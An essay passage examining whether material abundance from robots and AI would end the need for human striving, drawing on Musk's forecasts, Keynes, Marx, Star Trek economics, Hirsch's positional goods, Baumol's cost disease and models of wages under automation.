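# Whether material abundance and automation would end the need for human striving

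## The claim that abundance will free people from striving

Post-scarcity is an imagined condition in which most material goods are available to everyone and take almost no human labour to produce. People who look forward to it usually also expect that once nobody has to struggle for a living, everyone can turn to better things, such as art or science. Karl Marx hoped for this in the 1850s, and the economist John Maynard Keynes gave the hope its best-known form in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930). The most prominent advocates of this view today build robots and artificial intelligence (AI).

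The most vocal of them is Elon Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX. Tesla is developing a humanoid robot called Optimus, and Musk expects machines like it to take over most of the work people now do. He has a financial stake in this, since his trillion-dollar pay package at Tesla includes a goal of delivering one million humanoid robots, as Fore (2026) points out in *Elon Musk says money might 'not even matter' in the future*.

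In January 2026 Musk told an audience at Davos that robots would one day outnumber people, and that there would be so many goods and services that nobody could think of anything else to ask for. Larry Fink, the head of the investment firm BlackRock, asked how people would then have a purpose. Musk granted that nothing is perfect but, according to the World Economic Forum's transcript, answered that "work that has to be done" cannot exist alongside "amazing abundance for all". He reasoned that if only some people could do the necessary work, the abundance would not reach everyone.

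The claim is close to true by definition if abundance means that machines meet every want, because people then have no necessary work left to do. Under any weaker definition, abundance and necessary work can coexist. A very rich society could still share a few hours of unavoidable work among its members, roughly as Keynes proposed.

Musk also said at an investment forum in November 2025 that work would be optional within ten to twenty years, like sport or a video game. Rogelberg (2026), in *Elon Musk says that in 10 to 20 years, work will be optional*, reports that he compared it to growing vegetables, which some people still do because they like it, although anyone can buy them in a shop. He used the same comparison in July 2026, in an interview with the editor of *The Economist*. According to Xi Chunying (2026) in *马斯克与《经济学人》主编谈了90分钟*, a Chinese commentary on that interview, Musk said that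 work may become a choice and stop being a condition of survival. The comparison does show that some people will put effort into things they could get without it. It does not show how many will, or what would happen to people who do not like gardening, and most of today's gardeners have a job, a pension or a family to fill the rest of the week.

Two months later Musk sounded different. On 29 September 2026, beside President Trump outside the West Wing, Musk promised everyone in the world better medical care than he gets himself. When a reporter called out, "Not if they haven't got a job," Musk replied that jobs were going to change and always had. Stanciuc (2026) records the exchange in *"AI, or SI, pardon me" will give you better healthcare* ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's new name for AI). Musk's example was the human computers, whole buildings of clerks who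 worked out bank interest by hand until machines took over. Kanchwala (2026), in *'Most Likely Outcome Is An Age Of Abundance'*, summed up his message as jobs evolving rather than disappearing.

The July and September forecasts are hard to reconcile. Losing a job would mean losing only a pastime if work were optional, but if jobs merely change, it means losing an income and, in the United States, quite possibly health insurance, which was presumably the reporter's point. The story of the human computers supports only the forecast that jobs will change, because the clerks still had to earn a living some other way after machines took over their calculations.

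The statements can be reconciled charitably by taking Musk to mean, as Hilotin (2026) does in *Elon Musk*, that demand for human labour could stay strong during a transition, with abundance as the long-term result. That is consistent with Musk's words and with an interview released three days before the White House event, in which he told the state-owned China Media Group that money might not matter in future and that robots would build you a castle if you wanted one. But on this reading, people now worried about their jobs would have to get through a transition of unknown length before they were free from necessary work.

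The income Musk promises has grown over time. In 2016 he saw a good chance of a universal basic income, a regular payment that guarantees everyone a minimum income. In 2023 he replaced it with "universal high income", a generous income for everyone drawn from what machines produce. In December 2026 he decided that "high" was an understatement and promised a "universal epic income" within five to ten years, enough for anyone to go to Mars. Gioino (2026), in *Meet Elon Musk's AI version of universal basic income*, traces this sequence and observes that Musk did not really explain how the robots' work would make society at large richer. Xi's account of the July interview comes closest to describing a mechanism. Governments would hand out money directly, and prices need not rise as long as the output of goods grows faster than the money supply.

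### Marx and Keynes

Some of this picture comes from fiction, though the underlying argument is older. Musk told Fink that he wanted to make *Star Trek* real. In that series, people on Earth have given up money and now work to better themselves. Musk has also cited Iain M. Banks's *Culture* novels, in which superintelligent machines run a world without money or ordinary jobs.

In his notebooks of 1857–58, the *Grundrisse*, Marx wrote that machinery could reduce the labour society needs to a minimum, and that everyone could use the time set free for artistic and scientific development. In the third volume of *Capital* he called this condition the realm of freedom, which begins where labour dictated by necessity ends and depends on a shorter working day. Marx differed from Musk on three points. He thought that some necessary labour would remain in any society, as the basis for the realm of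 freedom. He did not expect machines to free anybody while capitalists owned them. And he pictured free time as a time for effort rather than rest. His example of truly free work in the *Grundrisse* was composing music, which he described as the most intense exertion.

Keynes wrote at the start of the Great Depression to argue his readers out of what he called "a bad attack of economic pessimism". He thought unemployment was rising partly because people were finding ways to save labour faster than they found new uses for it. He called this technological unemployment and considered it a passing phase. He was interested in the long-run trend. He estimated that the average person's standard of living hardly changed between 2000 BC and 1700, with the best periods at most twice as good as others, and that it then rose about fourfold in Europe and the United States as capital and inventions accumulated.

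Keynes based his forecast for the next hundred years on compound growth. Capital growing at 2 per cent a year multiplies by more than seven in a century, and he estimated that technical efficiency was growing by over 1 per cent a year. He predicted that by about 2030 people in "progressive countries" would live between four and eight times as well as they did in 1930. The forecast was less daring than it looked, because a fourfold rise over a century takes growth of only 1.4 per cent a year, and an eightfold rise takes 2.1 per cent.

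Growth alone might not end striving, because people eight times as rich might want eight times as much. Keynes therefore distinguished absolute needs, which we feel whatever our neighbours have, from relative needs, which we feel only because satisfying them lifts us above our neighbours. (Economists now call goods that meet relative needs positional goods.) He conceded that relative needs may be insatiable, since they rise with the general standard of living. But he thought absolute needs could be met, perhaps quite soon, in the sense that people would then prefer to spend their energies on something other than getting more. He concluded that the struggle for subsistence, or "the economic problem", might be solved or nearly solved within a century, given no important wars and no important increase in population.

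Neither of Keynes's conditions held. A world war began nine years later, and the world's population has roughly quadrupled since he wrote. His treatment of relative needs is a bigger weakness in the argument, though. He admitted that these needs might have no limit but said little more about them. If people will work long hours to keep ahead of their neighbours, they can go on striving much as before even in a country that meets every absolute need.

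Most people remember the essay for its fifteen-hour week, which Keynes proposed mainly as a remedy for idleness. They tend to misremember it as a prediction that people would need to work only fifteen hours a week, which is the version Gioino gives. Keynes wrote that for many ages to come the "old Adam" in us will be so strong that everybody will need some work in order to be contented. He therefore suggested sharing the remaining work as widely as possible. He thought three hours a day would satisfy most people and "put off the problem for a great while", meaning the problem of what to do with their freedom.

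Keynes worried about abundance more than his reputation as a prophet of leisure suggests. He argued that humans had evolved to solve the economic problem, so solving it would deprive them of their traditional purpose. He thought "with dread" of ordinary people having to discard, within a few decades, habits bred into them over countless generations, and he expected something like a general "nervous breakdown". We have been "trained too long to strive and not to enjoy", he wrote. He told of a charwoman whose idea of heaven was to do nothing forever while others sang the psalms. He remarked that life there would be tolerable only for those who did the singing, and that few of us can sing.

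His evidence was thin. He cited two groups and gave no figures for either. The first was the wives of well-to-do men in England and the United States, who no longer had to cook or mend and, he said, could find nothing more amusing to do. The second was rich people with private incomes, whom he saw as an early example of how everyone else would live. He thought most of them had "failed disastrously". But law and custom kept many of the wives out of the professions, so their unhappiness may have owed as much to those restrictions as to wealth. The rich people he had in mind had "no associations or duties or ties", so it is unclear whether they suffered from having no need to earn or from having nobody who depended on them, and these problems call for different remedies.

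Keynes felt sure that with more experience people would use abundance quite differently from the rich of his day. He looked forward to a time when the love of money would count as a mental disorder and people would honour those who take direct enjoyment in things. But he claimed only that abundance "opens up the possibility of benefit", and that the peoples who gain from it will be those who have kept alive "the art of life". He was confident that most people would learn that art, but gave no argument that they would. He also wanted to put off the change of morals for at least another hundred years, because he thought avarice was still useful.

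### Two meanings of the need to strive

Keynes's forecast and his dread are about different things, although the same words can describe both. "Human beings need to strive" may mean that people have to strive to get food, housing and medicine. It may also mean that they have to strive to live well, because a life without difficult goals goes badly however well supplied it is. Abundance could end the first need and leave the second unchanged. Similarly, a lift ends the need to climb the stairs to the fifth floor but not the body's need for exercise, which it may make harder to meet.

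At Davos, when Fink asked about living well, Musk talked about material goods and said that necessary work must disappear if everyone is to have plenty. He could be entirely right about that without helping someone who wonders what reason they would have to get up in the morning.

Keynes held a position somewhere in between. He thought that people of his time, and for ages afterwards, would be discontented without work, but he attributed this to instinct and training and hoped that people would outgrow it. If he was right, the harm that abundance does is temporary, and patience and better education may deal with it. But if striving is part of what makes a life good, people will still need it however much they practise leisure. Evidence that people suffer when their work disappears is not enough by itself to decide between these views, since both predict it.

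Striving here means sustained effort, paid or unpaid, towards a goal that is hard to reach. Necessary striving is effort people make because they would otherwise go without something they need that another person or a machine could supply, such as a farmer's work to get a crop in before the rains. Chosen striving is effort people make though nothing they need depends on it, as when an amateur trains for a marathon. If a good life requires striving, chosen striving can meet that requirement, and a person who never chooses any will be worse off even if they have all the goods they need.

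Striving is different from effort, work and paid employment. Effort is exertion of any kind, including opening a stiff jar. Work is activity that produces something useful, and much of it is easy or unpaid. Paid employment is work done for a wage. A night watchman on a quiet site has paid employment but hardly strives, while a man sending off his two-hundredth job application after a year out of work is striving hard without being employed. Musk's forecast that work will be optional is mostly about paid employment. A world without paid employment could still contain a great deal of work, and people in it could strive more or less than they do now.

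### The utopian case in five premises

Utopians conclude that abundance will free people from the need to strive and that they will live better for it. This follows from automation only if five assumptions are true.

1. Machines can make what people want plentiful. Musk's forecast depends on several advances arriving together; Hilotin lists more capable AI, cheap and reliable humanoid robots, automated manufacturing, and ample energy and computing power. The economist Ioana Marinescu told Rogelberg that she too expects full automation in the end. She doubts the timetable, because robots are still expensive and highly specialised. "What people want" also covers more than Keynes's absolute needs, and a machine that could feed and house the world might be unable to supply the rest.

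2. Everyone gets a secure share. Musk told Fink that the benefits of AI would spread naturally, since AI companies want as many customers as they can find. When the podcaster Tim Pool asked him in December 2026 where the average person would get the buying power to be a customer, he replied, Gioino reports, with the economics of leasing a robot. The investor Vinod Khosla attached a condition to the forecast that money will not matter in 2036: "only if the politics permits this great abundance", in the words that Lichtenberg (2026), in *Elon Musk's vision of a post-money future got mocked*, quotes. The share has to be secure as well as large. People whose income might stop next year still have every reason to strive for goods.

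3. People freed from want turn to higher pursuits. Advocates disagree about which pursuits these are. Marx had in mind composers hard at work. Keynes admired people who enjoy the present, and he made fun of the "purposive" man who loves only his cat's kittens' kittens and never the cat. Musk's examples are sport, video games and vegetables. A population that spent its days as Keynes wished would disappoint Marx, so a test of this premise has to settle first what counts as success.

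4. They are better off for it. Musk is unsure of this himself. In January 2026 he asked of a world in which you get all the things you want, "is that actually the future you want?", since your job would not matter in it. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Elon Musk says saving for retirement is irrelevant*, adds that he warned of social unrest alongside the high income. "Better off" is ambiguous too, because a person can be satisfied with life and in a poor mood, or cheerful and without any sense of purpose.

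5. Those pursuits keep their point even if machines do them better. Keynes had no cause to consider this. His machines farmed, mined and manufactured, and they left the singing to people. Musk did raise it, at a conference in 2024, when he asked whether your life has meaning if computers and robots can do everything better than you can. The best he could suggest, as Rogelberg reports, was that human beings might still have a role in giving meaning to AI.

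The premises can fail in different ways. If machines cannot make enough, or if a few owners keep the output, people will still have to strive to meet their needs. If people have plenty but use it badly, or find that nothing they do matters any more, they will be free of that necessity but disappointed with the result. Somebody who expects that disappointment may still want the machines, because ending hunger and dangerous work would be a great good even if everyone it freed spent the afternoon in front of a screen. That benefit is reason enough to produce and share abundance. The larger promise, that people will flourish once they no longer have to struggle, also depends on the premises about conduct and well-being, which more automation cannot make true.

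## What would be plentiful and what would stay scarce

The utopian case rests on the premise that machines can make what people want plentiful. The premise fails for anything that would stay scarce, meaning that people would take more of it than there is if it were free. *Star Trek* is a useful test because its writers gave their characters almost perfect machines and then had to decide what people would still lack. The series can show which wants the writers, and the economists who have argued about it since, could not imagine a machine meeting, though it cannot show how real people would behave.

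### The Star Trek economy

*Star Trek: The Next Generation*, which began in 1987, is set in the 24th century, when Earth belongs to a union of planets called the Federation. Replicators there make meals, clothes, tools and most other objects on request. In *Star Trek Knew 50 Years Ago That Robots Would Take All of Our Jobs*, Saadia (2016) calls the replicator the last machine, since nobody could improve on it, and stresses that the Federation chose to let everyone use it for free. The Ferengi, a species of traders, have the same machine and charge for it. Saadia also wrote *Trekonomics* (2016), a book on how such an economy could work, and much of the later argument concerns his reading of the series.

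In *Star Trek*, Captain Jean-Luc Picard explains his society's economy twice. In "The Neutral Zone" (1988), his crew thaw out Ralph Offenhouse, a financier from the late 20th century, who wants his fortune back. Picard tells him that money and material needs no longer exist. Offenhouse asks what challenge is left. Picard answers, as Barr quotes him in *Smith, Marx, and... Picard?*, "The challenge, Mister Offenhouse, is to improve yourself. To enrich yourself. Enjoy it." In the film *First Contact* (1996), a woman from the 21st century asks what his starship cost, and he says that people of his time work "to better ourselves and the rest of humanity".

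Gene Roddenberry, who created *Star Trek*, ruled that the Federation had no money, but characters in the programmes still buy drinks, gamble and mention "Federation credits". Ronald D. Moore, who wrote for several of the later series, thought the rule was nonsense. *The Economy of the Federation*, an article on the fan site Ex Astris Scientia, tries to reconcile the evidence and concludes that money has vanished from everyday life but that people may still need credits for handmade goods, personal services and foreign trade.

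Some things stay scarce even in *Star Trek*. In *Star Trek: Voyager*, a ship stranded far from home has to save energy, and its crew soon start using replicator rations as money. In the *Deep Space Nine* episode "In the Cards" (1997), Jake Sisko wants an antique baseball card that is up for auction, but he has no money to bid with. He repeats Picard's line about bettering ourselves, and when his Ferengi friend Nog asks what that means, he says it means we don't need money. As Akiva Malamet recounts in an article for Econlib, an economics website, the two friends get the card through a chain of trades in which they take over duties that Starfleet officers dislike.

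Several other things stay scarce. Replicators cannot make dilithium, the crystal that starship engines depend on, and they do not usually make whole starships. Command positions are also limited, since each ship has only one captain. Replicators can produce gumbo and any amount of wine, but not wine from the Picard family's vineyard in France or a table at the New Orleans restaurant that Jake's grandfather runs. Slate's *Star Trek economy federation is only mostly post scarcity* (2013) explains that customers value these products because somebody makes them in the old way, so better technology cannot speed up their production.

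Saadia builds his account on that last shortage. "What is not abundant in Star Trek's universe is the captain's chair," he said in an interview excerpted in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*. He argues that when anyone can have any object, owning things impresses nobody, so people compete for reputation. In passages of his book quoted by the economist Robin Hanson in Overcoming Bias' *Star Trek As Fantasy*, this competition is polite but merciless, ambitious people work without respite, and performance anxiety is a common mental illness. Varoufakis (2025), in *Star Trek a humanist communist manifesto for our times*, describes a gentler motive. The restaurant owner cooks because he loves the look of appreciation on his neighbours' faces.

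These characters all strive hard, though none of them would go hungry if they stopped. In the series, chosen striving has replaced necessary striving, so people who cite it as a picture of life after struggle are mistaken.

It is weak evidence about everyone else, though. The programmes follow Starfleet officers, the most driven people in the Federation, and an audience would not watch an idle crew. In Howell's *New Book 'Trekonomics' Investigates Challenges of a No-Money Universe*, Saadia says he wished the series showed more ordinary citizens, because he wanted to know whether they would study or just relax. He adds that such a society would have to be more accepting of people who prefer to do little.

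### What economists objected to

The economist Paul Krugman made the simplest objection at a fan convention in 2015, as reported in CNN Money's *Can Star Trek's world with no money work?* (2015). Replicators can make any *thing* you want, he said, but Americans spend only about 30 per cent of their income on things and 70 per cent on services, and replicators do not help with services. If goods became free and the price of services did not change, a household that had spent $30 of every $100 on goods could buy about 43 per cent more services. That would be very welcome, but Keynes was hoping for a standard of living four to eight times as high.

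Energy is another difficulty. Saadia regards dilithium as something society needs but no individual shops for. In *Does Star Trek Boldly Go Beyond Scarcity?* (2016), published by the free-market foundation FEE, Fred Roeder replies that replicators run on energy, so everyone who orders a meal uses dilithium indirectly. One person could drain the Federation's supply by replicating enough larger-than-life action figures to fill a galaxy. Roeder thinks only a price for energy or central planning could prevent this. But a government could combine the two by giving everyone a generous free allowance and charging for anything beyond it, so most people would never notice the limit. Slate interprets the Federation's credits in much this way.

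Roeder also asks who gets the cottage on a cliff that has a perfect view of Saturn and room for only one. Saadia answers that luxury no longer captivates people, so few would want the cottage badly. Roeder points out that people in the series clearly do want dinner in New Orleans and a good vintage, and that nobody explains what happens when more people want to dine than a restaurant can seat.

Barr, an economist at Rutgers University, allows that reputation can motivate people to do work nobody enjoys in a small community, where everyone knows who does their share. He doubts that it would get the septic tanks emptied in a society of billions. Hanson adds that even capable people direct their effort badly when they pursue prestige. He says academics neglect useful problems that offer no good opportunity to impress one another.

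Peter Gerdes, commenting on another Econlib article, partly answers this objection by arguing that an economy without wages can still offer incentives, as when Star Trek characters accept dull or dangerous postings for a better chance of a command. Musk would answer that a robot can empty the tank. The objection is serious for the Federation, where people still tend bar and sweep floors, but much less serious for a world with the robots he promises.

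### Goods, energy and materials

Manufactured goods would be the easiest to make plentiful. The price of a shirt covers cotton, energy, machines and labour, and machines that make and repair other machines could remove most of the labour at every stage. Saadia offers the satellite navigation system GPS as a replicator that already exists. It costs the US government about $1 billion a year and serves some three billion receivers, or roughly 33 cents each, and an additional user adds no cost. Wikipedia also serves additional readers at almost no cost. But these examples make the argument look stronger than it is, because they consist of information, which millions of people can use at once. Two people cannot eat the same dinner, and although physical goods can become very cheap, each one still uses some energy and material.

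How much energy a replicator needs depends on how it makes things. A cup of tea weighs about a quarter of a kilogram. Creating that much matter from energy, which is how the replicator supposedly works, would take about 6 terawatt-hours, or nearly two hours' output from all the world's power stations. A machine that only rearranged atoms would need far less energy, but somebody would have to supply the atoms. An article in The Elysian, an online magazine, points out that a machine able to make everything people now use would need every element in those things, including the gold in a phone's electrical contacts. An interviewer for Strange Horizons asked Saadia whether the Federation's abundance rests on mining that happens off screen.

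Energy and materials can become much cheaper than they are now, because better machines can find ore, recycle it and build solar panels. They would become scarce again if wants grew as fast as supply, and some of the wants that advocates mention are very large. Musk, for example, imagines a castle for everyone. Robots might well be able to build eight billion castles, but finding land for them would be harder, since the Earth has only about 1.3 hectares of habitable land per person, including all the farms and forests.

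### Land, location and Hirsch's positional goods

The economist Fred Hirsch made shortages of this kind the subject of *Social Limits to Growth* (1976). He divided the economy into a material part, which covers whatever people can produce with less and less labour and no loss of quality, and a positional part, which covers things that are scarce "in some absolute or socially imposed sense" or that crowding spoils. Tyssedal (2025), in *What is a positional good?*, reconstructs Hirsch's positional good as a scarce good whose supply is fixed or nearly fixed, at least in the short or medium term, unless its quality declines. Hirsch's examples include paintings by Old Masters, beautiful landscapes, unspoilt holiday spots and leadership jobs. He called these goods positional because who gets them usually depends more on how a buyer's income ranks against other people's than on its size.

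Suppose a hundred households all want one of ten houses on a small lake, and each would pay up to a quarter of its income in rent. The ten richest households get the houses because they can outbid the eleventh. If the eleventh earns $40,000 a year, it will offer at most $10,000, so the rent settles just above that. If machines then raise every income eightfold, the top of Keynes's range, the eleventh household will earn $320,000 and offer up to $80,000. The rent will rise to just above that, and the same ten households will live by the lake.

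The rent could rise faster than incomes. If machines make food, clothes and furniture almost free, households have little else to spend money on and may offer half their income to live by the lake. The eleventh household would then bid $160,000, sixteen times its old offer. Whoever owns the houses collects the difference, which is one reason ownership matters.

Hirsch was most interested in how this affects effort. The eleventh household can overtake the tenth by working longer hours, but the tenth can do the same, and both may end up working more without changing who gets the house. He described a similar race for leadership jobs. As more people gain the qualification that used to be enough, employers ask for a higher one, and everyone studies longer for the same number of posts. *Progress on Tiptoe* (1977), The Harvard Crimson's review of the book, compares this to a circus crowd in which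 one man stands on tiptoe to see better and soon everyone is on tiptoe.

The argument has limits. Tyssedal notes that competition for these goods is not strictly zero-sum when their supply is only nearly fixed, since people can build a few more houses or a new road to relieve a crowded one. Robots could restore damaged countryside, and cheap, fast transport would bring more lakes within reach. Gershuny (1978), in *Standing on each other's shoulders?*, objects to the claim, which he attributes to Hirsch, that growth only inflates the prices of scarce positional goods. The lake example supports this objection, because all hundred households end up far richer in everything except lakes. Lee (2016), in *Fred Hirsch's Social Limits to Growth*, accepts that not everyone can have a holiday home in the Hamptons or send their children to Harvard, but thinks Hirsch drew needlessly gloomy conclusions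 from this.

The town could also end the competition by assigning the ten houses by lottery, or by letting each family have one for a year in turn. The houses would be just as scarce, but nobody could get one by working harder. So a fixed supply leads to striving only where effort improves a person's chances. Abolishing money would not be enough to end the competition, because people might still compete through connections, years of service or a place in a queue. The Federation presumably chooses its captains in some such way.

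### Human time and Baumol's cost disease

Krugman's point about services goes back to the 1960s, when the economists William Baumol and William Bowen studied the finances of orchestras and theatres. They noticed that a string quartet still needed four players and took as long to perform as when it was written, while manufacturing had become vastly more productive. Musicians' pay had to rise roughly in step with pay elsewhere, or they would have left for other jobs, so concerts became more expensive relative to manufactured goods. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, and it applies to teaching, nursing, childcare and any other service that machines do not speed up.

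The effect is easy to see in an economy that produces only shirts and haircuts. At first an hour's work yields one shirt or one haircut, so they cost the same, and a customer who buys equal numbers of each spends half his money on haircuts. Then machines let a shirtmaker produce eight shirts an hour. Barbers must still earn as much as shirtmakers, so a haircut now costs as much as eight shirts. A customer who still buys equal numbers of each spends eight-ninths of his money on haircuts, although barbers work as they did before.

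The word "disease" is misleading here because the customer is better off. Two hours' pay used to buy one shirt and one haircut, and now it buys nearly 1.8 of each. Baumol insisted that a society whose productivity is rising can afford its more expensive services. But even if shirts cost nothing, two hours' pay would buy only two haircuts. Fully automating shirtmaking can therefore at most double what people have, as long as they want shirts and haircuts in equal numbers.

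AI could raise the ceiling because it can perform services. When software diagnoses an illness, gives a lesson or drafts a contract, the cost depends on computing power, which manufacturers can make cheaper, rather than on a professional's hourly pay. Krugman could reasonably treat services as something replicators do not provide, but that limit does not apply to AI. Musk's promise of better medical care makes sense only if machines provide most of the care. However, a good part of Krugman's 70 per cent would remain. American statistics count rent as a service, and some rent pays for location, which AI cannot reproduce.

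People also buy some services because a person performs them. Recordings have made music almost free, yet audiences still pay to hear a quartet live. Some patients will want a human nurse to sit with them even if a machine takes better readings. If AI takes over everything else, such services may take up a growing share of spending, and the cost disease will reappear in a smaller part of the economy.

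Their price is hard to predict because Baumol's mechanism would no longer work in the usual way. Barbers' pay rose in the example because the shirt factory would otherwise have hired them. If factories need no workers, factory wages no longer push up pay elsewhere, and an hour of a person's time costs whatever persuades that person to give it up. People with a secure income might play the cello for strangers for free but refuse to sit up all night with a stranger's father at any price, while people without one might sit up with him for very little.

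Machines can free time that people now spend on other work, but otherwise they cannot increase the total supply of human attention by much. Every hour of care someone receives is an hour somebody else gives, so on average people cannot receive more than they give. This is partly why the economist Roy Harrod, from whom Hirsch took some of his ideas, classed mansions with large staffs as oligarchic wealth, meaning satisfactions that the majority could never have. Robots could staff the mansions, but there would not be enough people to give everybody a devoted human tutor, cook and nurse.

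### Status and being needed

Some goods lose their value once everyone has them. Claassen (2009), in *Scarcity*, divides Hirsch's positional goods into those people want as a sign of distinction and those that other people's use spoils, such as a quiet beach. Many later writers reserve the word "positional" for goods whose value depends on others not having them. First place is the purest case. Automation cannot put more than a tenth of the people in a ranking in its top tenth.

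Machines can still change what people compete over. If a replicator can copy any Paris dress, wearing one no longer sets anyone apart, so people who want status have to seek it elsewhere. Saadia expects them to seek it through talent and service. That would be an improvement, because when people compete to discover a vaccine, even the losers benefit from it. But abundance could also make status harder to earn. A rich person today can buy a status symbol in an afternoon, while a reputation as a scientist takes decades of work and may never come.

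Being loved or needed by particular people is scarce in a different way, because no amount of a substitute will do. If a man wants his daughter to visit, another visitor cannot replace her. Her visit depends on her choosing to come, so nobody can manufacture it for him. Machines could help indirectly by giving her free time and a cheap journey.

They could also make matters worse. People often feel needed because they supply something their family or neighbours would otherwise lack, and abundance removes that lack. The New Orleans restaurant owner's neighbours could all replicate their dinner, so they no longer need him to cook and come because they like him and his food. That may be enough for a popular cook. Someone who was never a very good cook, but was once the only person who would feed the children, has lost more.

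### Whether wants have a limit

Keynes thought only relative needs might be insatiable, but others doubt that even ordinary material wants have a limit. Niemeier's blog post *Trekonomics* (not Saadia's book of the same title) quotes the economist Robert Murphy's observation that Americans live better in many respects than Louis XIV did, yet nearly all of them still want more goods. Hirsch's *The Neglected Realm of Social Scarcity* argues that no amount of growth can satisfy the desires for distinction, exclusive access and leadership. Business Insider reports that at the 2015 convention the economist Brad DeLong called human beings "status-seeking creatures" and Krugman said the trouble with utopia is people, not a lack of scarcity.

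Many particular wants do have a limit. People with free tap water do not drink all day. Saadia thinks the same would be true of objects in general once everyone felt sure they could always get them, because much of what looks like greed is insurance or display. Murphy's observation does not refute this, because the Americans he describes have bills, neighbours with larger houses and no guarantee about next year. Their wish for more could come from insecurity or rivalry as easily as from an unlimited appetite for goods. Nobody has yet observed a whole population both rich and permanently secure.

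Whether human wants are endless also matters less for striving than it seems to. Almost anybody would accept a yacht as a gift, but far fewer would get up at five every morning for years to earn one. Even if wants were endless, people might stop striving once the next thing they wanted was no longer worth the work. To keep going, they would need a want strong enough to justify the effort, and rivalry seems more likely to supply one than the desire for more possessions.

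Even rivalry may be less bleak than Hirsch supposed, because people can divide one contest into many. Robert Nozick similarly suggested in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that people's self-esteem would differ less in a society with no single agreed measure of worth. If a thousand people compete for one title, only one wins, but if they form a hundred clubs of ten, each with its own pursuit, a hundred win. If everyone joins seven such clubs and has an equal and independent chance in each, about half will be the best in at least one. Gerdes sees something like this in open-source software, where volunteers give their work away and value recognition as contributors or project leaders.

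In practice, fewer people would win, because talents overlap and the same person may win at chess, choir and gardening. A title is also worth less when only ten people care about it. Modern communications make local success less impressive too. The best singer in a village once had no competition, but her neighbours can now hear the best singers in the world whenever they like. Dividing the contest helps only people who can value a local success without comparing it with everyone else's. It doesn't help the ninety households without a lakeside house unless some of them come to prefer living in the hills.

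But those ninety households have everything they need. They can choose whether to strive for a place at the lake, and they can stop without serious loss. Today, people competing for a school place or a senior job often lack that choice, because their income and medical care depend on the result. They have to compete even if they would happily ignore the ranking. Machines that multiplied the supply of goods would not change this if people still had to win the competition to get their share.

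## Whether everyone would share in the abundance

Most people today get their share of what the economy produces by working. Roughly 60 per cent of national income goes to workers as pay (the labour share), and the rest goes to the owners of companies, machines, buildings and land. The second premise of the utopian case is that everybody would have a secure share of the abundance, but the machines that create it might also eliminate the work that most people depend on for their share.

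### How output can rise while wages fall

Suppose an office pays a bookkeeper $200 a day, and then software becomes able to do the same work using $40 of computing power. The office now has no reason to pay a person more than $40, so the cost of the machine sets a ceiling on the wage. The bookkeeper can accept $40 or look for work that machines cannot do yet. Workers got through earlier waves of automation by moving to such work. But if machines can do every job, every job has such a ceiling, and the best a worker can do is find the one where it is highest.

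In *We Won't be Missed*, the economist Restrepo (2025) imagines an economy in which computers, controlling robots where necessary, can do every useful kind of work, and in which the supply of computing power keeps growing. Once machines do all the work that growth depends on, a person's work is worth at most as much as the computing power it would take to replace them. If all the world's workers together can do as much as 100 units of computing power, they earn half of all income when the economy has 100 units installed, and 1 per cent when it has 10,000. Over that period, output grows about fiftyfold while total wages stay the same.

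Wages stop growing in this model, but they do not fall to zero. Restrepo proves that workers as a group earn at least as much as they did before AI. They could always set up a zone without AI and produce there what they produce today, so a competitive economy has to pay them at least that much to work outside that zone. Individuals can still lose badly. People with a scarce skill earn extra because nobody else can do the work, and they lose that premium once a machine can do the last task that required them.

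The guarantee also assumes that labour and computing power are the only scarce things. People in a zone without AI would need land and energy, and the owners of the machines would want those too. For example, a farmer might grow $20,000 worth of food a year on rented land and keep $15,000 after paying $5,000 in rent. If a company then offers the landlord $18,000 a year to cover the land with solar panels for a data centre, the farmer can stay only by matching the offer, which leaves $2,000. Restrepo replies that wages and land rents taken together would still not fall, and in this case they don't, since the farmer and the landlord still share $20,000. But $13,000 of it has moved from the farmer to the landlord, a loss the farmer would have avoided by owning the land.

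Korinek and Suh are more pessimistic in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*. They find that wages can rise forever if automation is slow enough, but collapse if machines become able to do all the work people do, which is what AGI (artificial general intelligence) means here. Wages can also fall before that point if automation outpaces the building of new machines, leaving too many workers competing for the remaining tasks. Resources that nobody can reproduce may make the fall worse.

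### Who owns the machines

A vanishing labour share would do little harm if everyone owned an equal part of the machines, but ownership is far more unequal than pay. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay by Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, gives figures for the United States. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and 42 per cent held no shares in 2022. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. It is 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and over 0.9 for shares in public companies.

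If all income came from wealth, and every kind of wealth became equally productive, the Gini coefficient for income would rise to about 0.75. The highest recorded for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Trammell thinks 0.75 is too optimistic, because the poorer half of Americans hold about half their wealth in property, mostly their own homes, and an ageing house near Kansas City, for example, contributes nothing to an automated economy. The companies likely to gain most are young, private and closed to small investors.

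In the past, wealth inequality partly corrected itself. When rich people bought more machines, there were fewer workers to operate each one, so each machine earned less and workers became more valuable. Robots that can work without people would remove that correction, and those who saved the most and earned the highest returns would keep pulling ahead of everyone else.

Musk expects AI companies to spread the benefits as they search for customers, but this would reach only customers who can pay. In a June 2026 interview that he and Trammell gave to Patel, the economist Alex Imas explained why an automated economy need not shrink when ordinary people lose their buying power. It would shrink only if the owners of capital wanted to buy nothing more and also stopped investing. Otherwise they can spend their income on more data centres and robots, and the economy can keep growing while everyone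 else buys very little.

### Whether demand for human work will last

Imas doubts that people will run out of paid work, though. About 40 per cent of American workers farmed in 1900 and fewer than 2 per cent do now, because food became cheap and people spent what they saved on other things. In *What will be scarce?*, he expects AI to shift spending in the same way towards what he calls the relational sector, which includes teaching, nursing, therapy, hospitality and other services that people value partly for the person providing them. In one of his experiments, bidders valued a human-made art print 44 per cent more when it was the only copy, but an AI-generated print only 21 per cent more. The richest fifth of American households spend about 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth overall, and the gap is wider for eating out, entertainment and education.

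This is suggestive, but people care unusually strongly about who made a work of art, and the households in the spending figures had no machine that could teach their children as well as a teacher. Imas told Patel that economists lack data on how much people would pay to keep a human involved.

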